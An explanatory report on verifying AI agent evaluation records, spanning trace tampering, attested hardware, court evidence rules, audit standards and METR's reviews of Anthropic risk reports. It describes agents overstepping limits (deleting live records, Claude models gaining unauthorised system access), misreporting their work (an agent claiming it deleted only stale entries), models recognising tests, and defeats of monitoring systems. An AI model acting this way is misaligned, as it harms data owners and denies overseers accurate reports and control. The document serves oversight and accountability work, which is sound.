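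Records can mislead even when no one intends it. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. For this reason or a similar one, its records lacked tool calls on 19 of 28 runs with one model. Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record is wrong. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, one of the best model readers flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals.

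A seal can't show that a record is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, and any signatures and hashes on them are valid in both cases, so no check of the log alone can establish that a person approved every email. Likewise, an evaluator's 40 sealed traces look the same whether it made 40 runs or made 400 and left out the rest.

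This limit affects the two sides of a dispute differently. If a developer says its agent never deletes live records, one authentic trace of a deletion refutes the claim. The developer can't prove the claim with its own sealed logs, because they could omit a deletion. Zhao shows that supporting such a claim requires independent records in which any violation would appear.

Recorders differ in how much they try to capture. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says it does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. In the September tests, NovaFabric recorded all the expected model calls and all the tool calls made through a common connection standard. But it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence that the scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event.

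The agent may also be able to tamper with the recording. A program that NovaFabric records can write to the folder that holds its own record. When the program ends, NovaFabric removes any links or special files planted there and marks the capsule as tampered with. But it would probably seal ordinary edits to the log, such as the false entries in the Hugging Face traces, with the rest of the record.

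A second record that the first recorder can't change helps against all of these problems. Dai and colleagues kept one outside the harness, covering the messages that passed between harness and model. They compared the two records to find anything omitted from the first or invented in it. On one set of runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider's stored copy of each call also matched the second record exactly.

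For run 17, the second record could be the database server's log if someone other than the evaluator ran the server, since an evaluator that controls both records can change both.

### Committing to a plan before the results

An evaluator can make it much harder to hide whole runs by committing to a plan before it starts:

1. Write down the prompts, the model version, the number of runs, the reasons for excluding a run and the rule for counting a deletion.
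2. Add a long random string to the plan, so that nobody can guess its contents from the hash, and publish the hash in a public log.
3. Before each run, enter its number in the log. Afterwards, enter the hash of its trace or a note that it crashed.
4. At the end, publish the plan, the random string and every result.

An outsider can then hash the plan and compare the result with the published hash. If the log lists 400 runs and the evaluator reports 40, the outsider can see that 360 are missing. The evaluator also can't change its definition of a live customer after seeing which definition gives the more alarming rate. Zhao would also have the plan state which records will be used to settle the claim and who writes them.

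The evaluator could still cheat by making runs in private, then logging only the alarming ones as if they had not yet started. The developer's usage records might reveal the extra runs. With an open-weight model and deterministic serving, the evaluator could rule this out by promising to take its seeds from a public random number not yet known, such as the next day's lottery draw. Runs made before the draw would almost certainly have the wrong seeds. The evaluator could also commit to several plans and reveal only the one that worked, so outsiders must be able to see every plan it has registered.

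Dai and colleagues followed this practice. For the runs with 84 clean records, they committed to every rule for their comparison before the records existed. They also registered 59 predictions for their later experiments and report that 45 held as written. Readers can see the other 14, which researchers could have left out if they had not registered them.

### Hardware that signs for what ran

Attested hardware can show that the evaluator used the model it named, which neither a sealed trace nor a registered plan can do. Some chips can run software in an isolated area designed so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that can't be extracted. An outsider who knows the hash of the approved software can then confirm that this software was running.

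*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system built on this principle. The developer loads an encrypted model into the isolated area, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see the other's material. The system runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

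The prototype was about 100 times slower than a GPU because it ran on ordinary processors. In testing, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens with isolation and $2.61 without it, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU seems to describe the processor without isolation. With isolation, the ratio is about 48.

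Newer GPUs have removed most of that slowdown when the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they did not test whether the protection holds. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that producing the signed statement takes about 1.2 seconds on a machine with an NVIDIA H200.

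An outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such protections. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access to the machine, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards faster designs that give up resistance to physical attacks. A signed statement is therefore weaker evidence if the evaluator keeps the machine in its own office than if a cloud company with no stake in the dispute hosts it.

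Attestation doesn't solve the problem of missing results either. Schnabl and colleagues assume that nobody blocks communications, so an operator who disliked a result might be able to stop it from being published. Their system also signs a single overall score for a set of questions. To support a claim about run 17, the test code would also have to output a hash of each trace, and the database would have to run inside the protected area or prove its replies in some other way.

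### Showing one entry and hiding the rest

The complete records investigators want can contain customers' personal data, passwords and a company's private instructions to its agent. NovaFabric stores the model's full requests and replies at every recording level. In the September tests, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials, but the October manual lists ordinary passwords and most personal data among the things its scanner can miss. The signed record of removals shows only what the scanner found, so it doesn't prove that no secrets remain.

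A company can use hashes to commit to a whole record while revealing only part of it. Suppose a log has four entries and the company publishes the top hash of their Merkle tree. To reveal entry 2, it hands over that entry, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The outsider recalculates the top hash from these. If it matches the published one, entry 2 was in the log when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. The other three entries stay hidden. The company needs to add random text to each entry before hashing it, or an outsider could work out a short entry, such as a customer's name, by trying likely values.

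*Agent Flight Recorder* combines this with encryption, so a company can disclose individual events. In the database case, the evaluator could show the developer the delete command and the database's reply without showing the customers' addresses. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses attested hardware in a similar conflict, where applicants want to know that a public body used the approved model and instructions, but the model has to stay private.

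Selective disclosure lets the company choose what others see. A delete command, for example, looks much worse without the earlier entry in which a user asked for it. If entries are numbered, the outsider at least knows that some are missing and can ask for a specific one, or ask someone both sides trust to read the whole log.

Deleting personal data from a sealed record breaks the hashes. An experimental NovaFabric feature avoids this by encrypting the personal data it detects about a chosen individual with a separate key, which is destroyed if that person's data has to be erased. The encrypted text stays in the record, so the seal remains valid, but nobody can read that part of the evidence again.

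## Computer records in court: the Post Office trials and the United States rules

A company that keeps complete, sealed records can still refuse to show them to outsiders. A court can order the company to hand them over, but in the British Post Office cases the most important records came out years after the convictions.

### The Horizon convictions

Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to compare the cash in the till with the figure in Horizon. When the till held less, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and it often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. But faults in Horizon had created some of these shortfalls when no money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied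 on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those cases.

English law made the figures hard to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record, before using the record in court. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this test because it found the test burdensome and thought most computer errors were either obvious or the result of someone entering the wrong data.

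Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 without replacing it, so courts returned to an older presumption that machines work. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) describes this as a rebuttable presumption that the computer was operating correctly at the time.

A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. The best evidence was in Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a list of software faults and how to handle them, and in its support team's incident records. Sub-postmasters couldn't see either, and they needed some sign of a fault to get a court to order disclosure, but the signs were in those records. They also couldn't easily demonstrate a fault by reproducing it, because some bugs appeared only in unusual conditions. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her expert asked for more of Fujitsu's data. The judge let the trial go ahead, the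 jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

The error log eventually came before a court in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by 555 sub-postmasters. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing it, and some earlier versions of its entries became available only after the hearings had ended. In December 2019 the judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

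In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it knew. In 2013 a barrister had warned the Post Office that its main technical witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had not told courts about bugs he knew of. The appellants' lawyers didn't see that advice until late 2020. The court upheld the other three convictions because Horizon's figures had not been essential to them. Courts had overturned only about 100 convictions by early 2024, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May 2024.

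Sealing Horizon's printouts would not have prevented any of this, because the printouts did come from Horizon and the errors were already in the figures when it printed them. The sub-postmasters needed the fault records and independent records to compare the figures with, such as a bank's or a customer's own record of a transaction.

Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on the presumption. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law, and the government that issued it left office in 2026. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, written after the call closed, still treats the presumption as current law and argues that it rests on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission. The article also mentions a bug in the court service's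 software that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

Restoring section 69 would not be enough for AI. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are uncertain by design. Such a system can work as intended and still give a wrong answer. A stricter test could also delay many prosecutions, including those for fraud and rape, because computer evidence is central to them and prosecutors would have to prove that every device works.

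### Genuine, reliable, persuasive

US federal courts have no general presumption like the English one. The party offering a computer record has to justify it, and the courts consider three questions separately.

| Question | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record genuine? (Rule 901) | the judge screens it, then the jury decides | enough evidence for a reasonable jury to say yes |
| Is the method behind an expert conclusion reliable? (Rule 702) | the judge | more likely than not |
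| How much does it prove? | the jury | none for a single item, but the whole case must meet the civil or criminal standard |

In most civil cases the whole case has to be more likely true than not. In criminal cases the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The first standard is low, so a judge who suspects that a trace is fake must still let the jury see it if a reasonable juror could think it genuine. Under the second standard, the judge has to be persuaded. Horizon's printouts would easily have met the first standard, and only an inquiry into how Horizon worked could have revealed the problem.

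### Authenticating a machine's output

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a record by describing the process that made it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result." In the database example, an engineer could explain how the server writes a log entry for each command and how often those entries have been wrong.

This rule mixes the first two questions, because a record can be genuine even if the process behind it is inaccurate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay, examines 19 federal opinions since 2020 that discuss the rule. In one, a court refused to accept data on a UPS truck's movements based on certificates alone, because they didn't address the system's accuracy. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal the rule. The committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules agrees it is an odd fit, but is reluctant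 to remove it in case courts need it for simple machines such as electric scales.

Since December 2017, two rules have often allowed parties to replace a live witness with a signed certificate. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains both rules.

Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates. In one of the article's examples, a technician in Boston certifies that Windows automatically logs every USB device connected to a computer and that a printout accurately shows the log. The other side gets notice and can inspect the certificate. If it doesn't dispute the process in time, the technician doesn't have to travel to Chicago for the trial.

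Rule 902(14) covers copies. For example, a technician in San Diego copies a suspect's phone and uses a hash to confirm that the copy matches the original. A second technician, in Atlanta, examines only the copy. The first technician can certify the copy instead of testifying about how it was made, but the second must still testify about the findings.

These handovers are part of a chain of custody, the record of who held an item between its creation and the trial and what each person did with it. Matching hashes can show that a file did not change between handovers, but not whether it changed before someone computed the first hash. If the evaluator hashed run 17's trace a month after the run, witnesses would have to account for that month. Courts usually let the jury decide how much a gap in the chain matters, unless the gap is serious enough to put the item's identity in doubt.

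A certificate doesn't settle everything in a record. The 2016 article describes *United States v. Browne*, in which Facebook's records could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. Prosecutors needed other evidence that the defendant had used one of the accounts, such as his admission to the police that it was his. Likewise, a certified trace doesn't by itself show which model wrote the replies.

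Certificates also have some of the danger of the English presumption. A Fujitsu engineer could have certified in good faith that Horizon produced accurate results, and a sub-postmaster without the error log could have done little to challenge the certificate. Under the United States rules, the other side can at least question the person who signed it, but that person may not know about the faults either.

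### When a machine gives an opinion

An expert witness faces a stricter test. Under Rule 702, in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes, the party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the jury through specialised knowledge
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- applies those methods reliably to the case

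The test doesn't clearly apply when an AI system gives the opinion and no expert testifies. In an article abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap. The first version applied the Rule 702 test to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The drafting committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish that version, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

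Supporters argue that parties could otherwise avoid the test by not calling an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* makes this argument, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and others think this already happens, especially in criminal cases.

Critics raised several objections:

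- The wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout.
- It might encourage what it was meant to control. NACDL (2026), the association of criminal defense lawyers, warned that it expressly envisaged AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the law professor Andrea Roth's reply that "the status quo already allows this."
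- It might be premature, since some commenters saw no problem yet and wanted to wait for the technology to develop.
- A jury might be unable to judge the evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether AI evidence that passes the test can be meaningfully challenged at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

Roth convincingly answers the second objection, because a rule that adds a test can hardly make such evidence easier to admit. The cross-examination problem is harder, but the committee's May 2026 revision reduces it by normally requiring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Other proof is allowed only in exceptional circumstances. The revision also requires notice and replaces "machine-generated" with a definition of artificial intelligence.

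The committee's draft explanatory note would have judges consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Allowing an audit as an alternative to reproduction matters for agents because few of their runs will repeat exactly. An outsider can still audit a run if the trace and the environment survive.

Rule 707 is not in force. In May, the committee held back the revised version so it could consult technical experts at a symposium in October. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they continue, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the essay on Rule 901(b)(9).

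Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions. The present definition covers only statements made by people, so a machine's output doesn't count. Bellin would extend the definition to AI. An agent's closing remark that it had deleted only stale entries would then be hearsay if the developer offered it as proof of that. The delete command probably wouldn't be, because an instruction isn't an assertion. This would match the evidence rules that Bousetouane and others propose for agents, which give recorded actions more weight than an agent's account of them.

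The committee has also drafted a rule for suspected fakes, Rule 901(c), but doesn't think courts need it yet. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with deepfake issues. Under the draft, someone who calls an item an AI fabrication must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely authentic than not.

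If applied to traces, the draft would stop a developer from rejecting a damning record merely by saying that anyone could have invented it. A failed Token-DiFR check with the correct weights, settings and seed might be enough to shift the burden. But the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not apply to a trace that someone edited by hand.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced passages from its articles. OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce those examples. If it took 20,000 attempts, for example, about one in 200 would have worked.

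The model produced those passages however many attempts it took, but the number of attempts matters for judging whether ordinary users would see such output. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had contributed to users' infringement. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he found the examples, together with allegations of widely publicised infringement by users, supported a "plausible inference" that users had infringed. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the Times didn't have to give a success rate.

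A plaintiff may be able to keep failed attempts private even later. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case that authors brought in California, a judge ruled in 2024 that the authors' lawyers didn't have to hand over prompts they had tried but left out of the complaint, because those prompts were part of their preparation for the case. This protection can hide the failed attempts that an outside checker would most want to count.

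In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including those of chats users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Stein rejected the objection because OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

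OpenAI also offered to search a sample of 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her order to produce all 20 million in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A company's search of its own logs can miss relevant records. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's first keyword search found traces covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. She postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

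On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a jury. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) gives its side of the evidence:

| Evidence | Amount | Result reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | 20 million | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| OpenAI's test prompts about 710 random works | over 68,000 outputs | none |
| OpenAI's prompts designed to extract text from 19 works | over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text, on average |
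| Similar tests by experts for three groups of publishers | over 250 million prompts | parts of under 2.6% of works |

OpenAI reports the first result as a rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim reproductions. Most conversations have nothing to do with news articles, so the rate is weak evidence of what happens when a user asks for one. The second test comes closer to that. No reproductions in 68,000 independent outputs would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one in 23,000 for prompts like those. But it wouldn't show what happens with other prompts, or what happened before OpenAI added the filter.

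The publishers' 250 million prompts instead test how much text someone can extract by trying hard. OpenAI objects that some of these tests used models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. That weakens them as evidence about users, but they can still show that a model has stored the text.

The publishers also rely on other facts. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the two sides' records barely overlap, since the publishers emphasise the 10.8 million articles they say the companies took. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists two orders of August 6, 2026 that narrowed the case by dismissing some claims by the Times and another publisher, Ziff Davis.

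In these rulings, the court made OpenAI preserve and produce records of what ChatGPT had written for other people. None of the rulings required ChatGPT to repeat the passages the Times had quoted. An outsider who doubts an evaluation can compel someone to preserve and produce such records only if a contract or a law allows it.

### Run 17 in court

Suppose the developer in the database example sues the evaluator for publishing a false report, and the evaluator wants to defend itself with its own records. The evaluator has to get those records admitted, whichever side has to prove the case overall.

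| What the evaluator files | What the developer attacks |
|---|---|
| An engineer's certificate on how the harness and database write their logs (Rule 902(13)) | The harness may drop entries, or the agent may have been able to edit them |
| A certificate that the copies match hashes of the originals (Rule 902(14)) | The evaluator could have edited the files before hashing them |
| A custody record from the run to the trial | Gaps, or several people sharing one account |
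| The developer's usage records for the time of the run | They may show that a call took place without showing what it contained |
| An expert's report on all 40 runs (Rule 702) | Missing runs, tuned prompts or a questionable definition of a live record |

The committee's note on Rule 707 suggests that an opponent could challenge an AI system's conclusion by showing that the system had been inconsistent before. The developer might try to use its ten clean runs this way, but the argument only makes sense for a system that is supposed to give the same answer every time.

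Rule 707 might not apply to the delete command, since the evaluator would offer it as something the agent did, not as an opinion. The rule would probably apply if another model had read the traces and judged that the agent deleted live records. To avoid a dispute over that model's reliability, the evaluator could show the jury the deleted rows, with an order record showing that each customer was active.

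The evaluator's explanation would be the easiest part for a court to exclude. An expert who had only read the agent's reasoning would struggle to show a reliable method for concluding that the agent put a clean-looking result ahead of its instructions. Rerunning the agent with a clearer instruction, or with the "last login" fields filled in, would give the expert a method to defend.

The developer could also ask for every other run the evaluator made, including those it never published. Once a party expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for losing them. Litigation is therefore more likely to expose 360 unreported runs than any check of the 40 published traces, if the evaluator kept the records and doesn't hide them.

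### Events and tendencies

Courts usually have to decide what happened on a particular occasion, while evaluators often claim that an agent tends to behave in a certain way. With some exceptions, American rules of evidence don't let a party use a person's past acts to argue that the person probably did the same thing again, partly because a jury might punish someone for having a bad character. But people often most want to know an agent's tendencies, and measuring them is not unfair to the agent.

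Courts and scientists also use different standards of proof. Suppose a contract lets a customer cancel if the agent deletes live records in more than 5% of test runs. If every possible rate had seemed equally likely before testing, three deletions in 40 runs would leave about an 85% chance that the true rate exceeds 5%. That would satisfy the civil standard. But the 95% confidence interval starts at 1.6%, so a scientist would say that the data don't rule out a rate below 5%. A jury wouldn't do this calculation, and its starting assumption favours high rates. Still, both conclusions can be correct because they use different thresholds.

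A court also has to decide on the evidence it has, and if that evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. An evaluator can leave the question open and run the test another 400 times. Courts do sometimes consider rates, such as how often a forensic method makes mistakes, but the next customer could not use a verdict that the agent failed in run 17 to estimate how often it will fail.

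## What auditors require, and how METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report

Unlike a court, an auditor can decide what evidence it needs, collect it, and decline to give an opinion if it doesn't get enough. Accountants have detailed rules for this because investors rely on company accounts they can't check themselves. The public is in a similar position with the reports that AI companies publish on the risks of their own models. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and the accountants' rules help in judging how much those reviews establish.

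### Enough evidence, and good enough

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies that sell shares to the American public. Its *AS 1105* requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence, and auditors need more where the risk of error is higher. "Appropriate" refers to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. More of the same kind of evidence can't make up for poor quality. In the database example, 40 closing remarks in which the agent says it removed only stale entries would be little better evidence than one.

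Whether evidence is relevant depends partly on which error a test is meant to find. To check that a recorded sale took place, an auditor can start from the entry in the accounts and look for proof of delivery. To check for sales missing from the accounts, the auditor starts from the deliveries and looks for the entries. Similarly, to test whether the deletion in run 17 happened, an auditor could start from the run's trace and look for the deletion in the database server's log. To test whether the evaluator left runs out, the auditor could start from the model provider's usage records and look for a reported run to match each one. The Hugging Face investigators found their missing traces this way, by starting from messages and looking for the agents that wrote them.

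AS 1105 also ranks sources by reliability, as general rules:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies.
- A company's own information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.

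When auditors use a company's own information, they have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep it so. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, PCAOB (2025) extends this requirement to electronic information that the company received from someone else and passed on to the auditor. If the evaluator forwarded the model provider's usage records, an auditor following this rule would have to check whether the evaluator had altered them, or test its controls over them, so it would be simpler to ask the provider for the records directly.

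### Seven procedures

AS 1105 describes seven ways to collect evidence. All of them could apply to the evaluator's report of three deletions in 40 runs.

| Procedure | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|
| Inspection | read the traces and compare the database before and after run 17 |
| Observation | watch the evaluator make some new runs |
| Inquiry | ask why the evaluator excluded certain runs |
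| Confirmation | get usage records straight from the model's provider |
| Recalculation | check that 3 in 40 is 7.5% |
| Reperformance | carry out the test, or the grading, independently |
| Analytical procedures | compare the bill for the model with the number of reported runs |

Auditors can never rely only on what a company's staff tell them. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when watched. AI models can do the same, and Anthropic says one limitation of its risk assessment is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

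AS 1105 defines reperformance as independently executing a procedure that the company's staff originally performed. Under this definition, the auditor has to repeat the procedure but need not get an identical result, so reperformance can work for agents even though their runs do not repeat. The auditor would then compare the two results statistically.

Under AS 1105, an auditor can examine every item, pick specific ones, or draw a sample. Results from picked items "cannot be projected to the entire population". A random sample can miss rare failures. If two of the 37 traces that the evaluator marked as clean actually contained deletions, a random sample of ten would miss both about 53% of the time. The standard suggests that auditors might examine every item when only a few are important, or when they can automate the work.

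### Working papers and levels of assurance

Auditors must also document their own work. Under AS 1215, the PCAOB standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the working papers what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The papers must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when, and must include significant evidence that contradicts the final conclusion. Firms keep them for seven years.

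Readers of a financial audit never see these papers. They rely on the auditor's opinion, and on the PCAOB's power to inspect the papers and penalise the audit firm.

The more assurance an opinion offers, the more work it requires. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and the auditor states that the accounts are fair. A review gives what international standards call limited assurance. The accountant mainly asks questions and looks for inconsistent figures, then reports only that they know of no important changes the accounts need.

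A reviewer of the evaluator's report might question the staff, check the arithmetic and say that nothing suggested the 7.5% was wrong. That statement would still be true if the evaluator had hidden 360 runs. An auditor would also have to test for unreported runs and check that the deleted rows were live before saying that the figure is right.

### The claim that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts it at 186 pages and says that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, which come to this:

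1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
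6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown misalignment of the pervasive kind.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

These claims are much harder to audit than the claim about run 17, where an auditor can look at the deleted row. Most of them are about how likely something is, and several concern problems that Anthropic hasn't found. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Because Claude is Anthropic's own model, its review counts as evidence from inside the company under the accountants' ranking.

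### METR agrees, but not because of the evidence

METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

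A reviewer can accept a report's conclusion while rejecting the case for it. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk if there were one. Even hundreds of reassuring results can leave the estimated risk almost unchanged if a dangerous model would be likely to produce them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and that 95% of safe models pass an alignment assessment. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only about 6.6% if 60% of dangerous models also pass, but to about 0.6% if just 5% of them do.

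When an argument relies on models' limited capabilities, outsiders can test the released models themselves. But the argument has to be made again for each new model, and METR describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. An argument based on good safeguards might still hold as models improve.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Findings like this make outside review worthwhile because people who have only the public report could not reach them, but those people cannot check them either.

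METR had gathered more evidence of its own for an earlier review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using its own measurements of the model, early results from tests it hadn't released, and non-public material from Anthropic. That month it also published the results of a test of Anthropic's controls. According to METR's *Updates* page, a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Auditors would call this a direct test of controls, which is stronger evidence about monitoring than any description of it. However, the test covered only some of the systems and took place months before the August report.

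### A fourth incident

Another case from the summer shows why auditors test whether a company's information is complete. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

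Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

That is a much better search, but the test of it is weak. It found all four incidents in the test, but a method that catches only 40% of such cases could do the same, and Anthropic already knew about all four. Random sampling wouldn't help much. If an auditor read 3,000 of the transcripts that the scan had set aside and found nothing, there could still be hundreds of thousands of incidents among the rest. It would be better for an auditor to plant realistic incidents in the transcripts, without telling whoever runs the search, and count how many the search finds.

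### Two reviews of automated research

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different danger, that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic's February report called the risk of a catastrophe from such automation very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

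After Anthropic revised the report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how it presented the evidence. METR still thought the evidence inadequate, so correcting the report's errors had not been enough to support its claim. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of other evidence such as its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

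For the August report, METR had much more access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's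 Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

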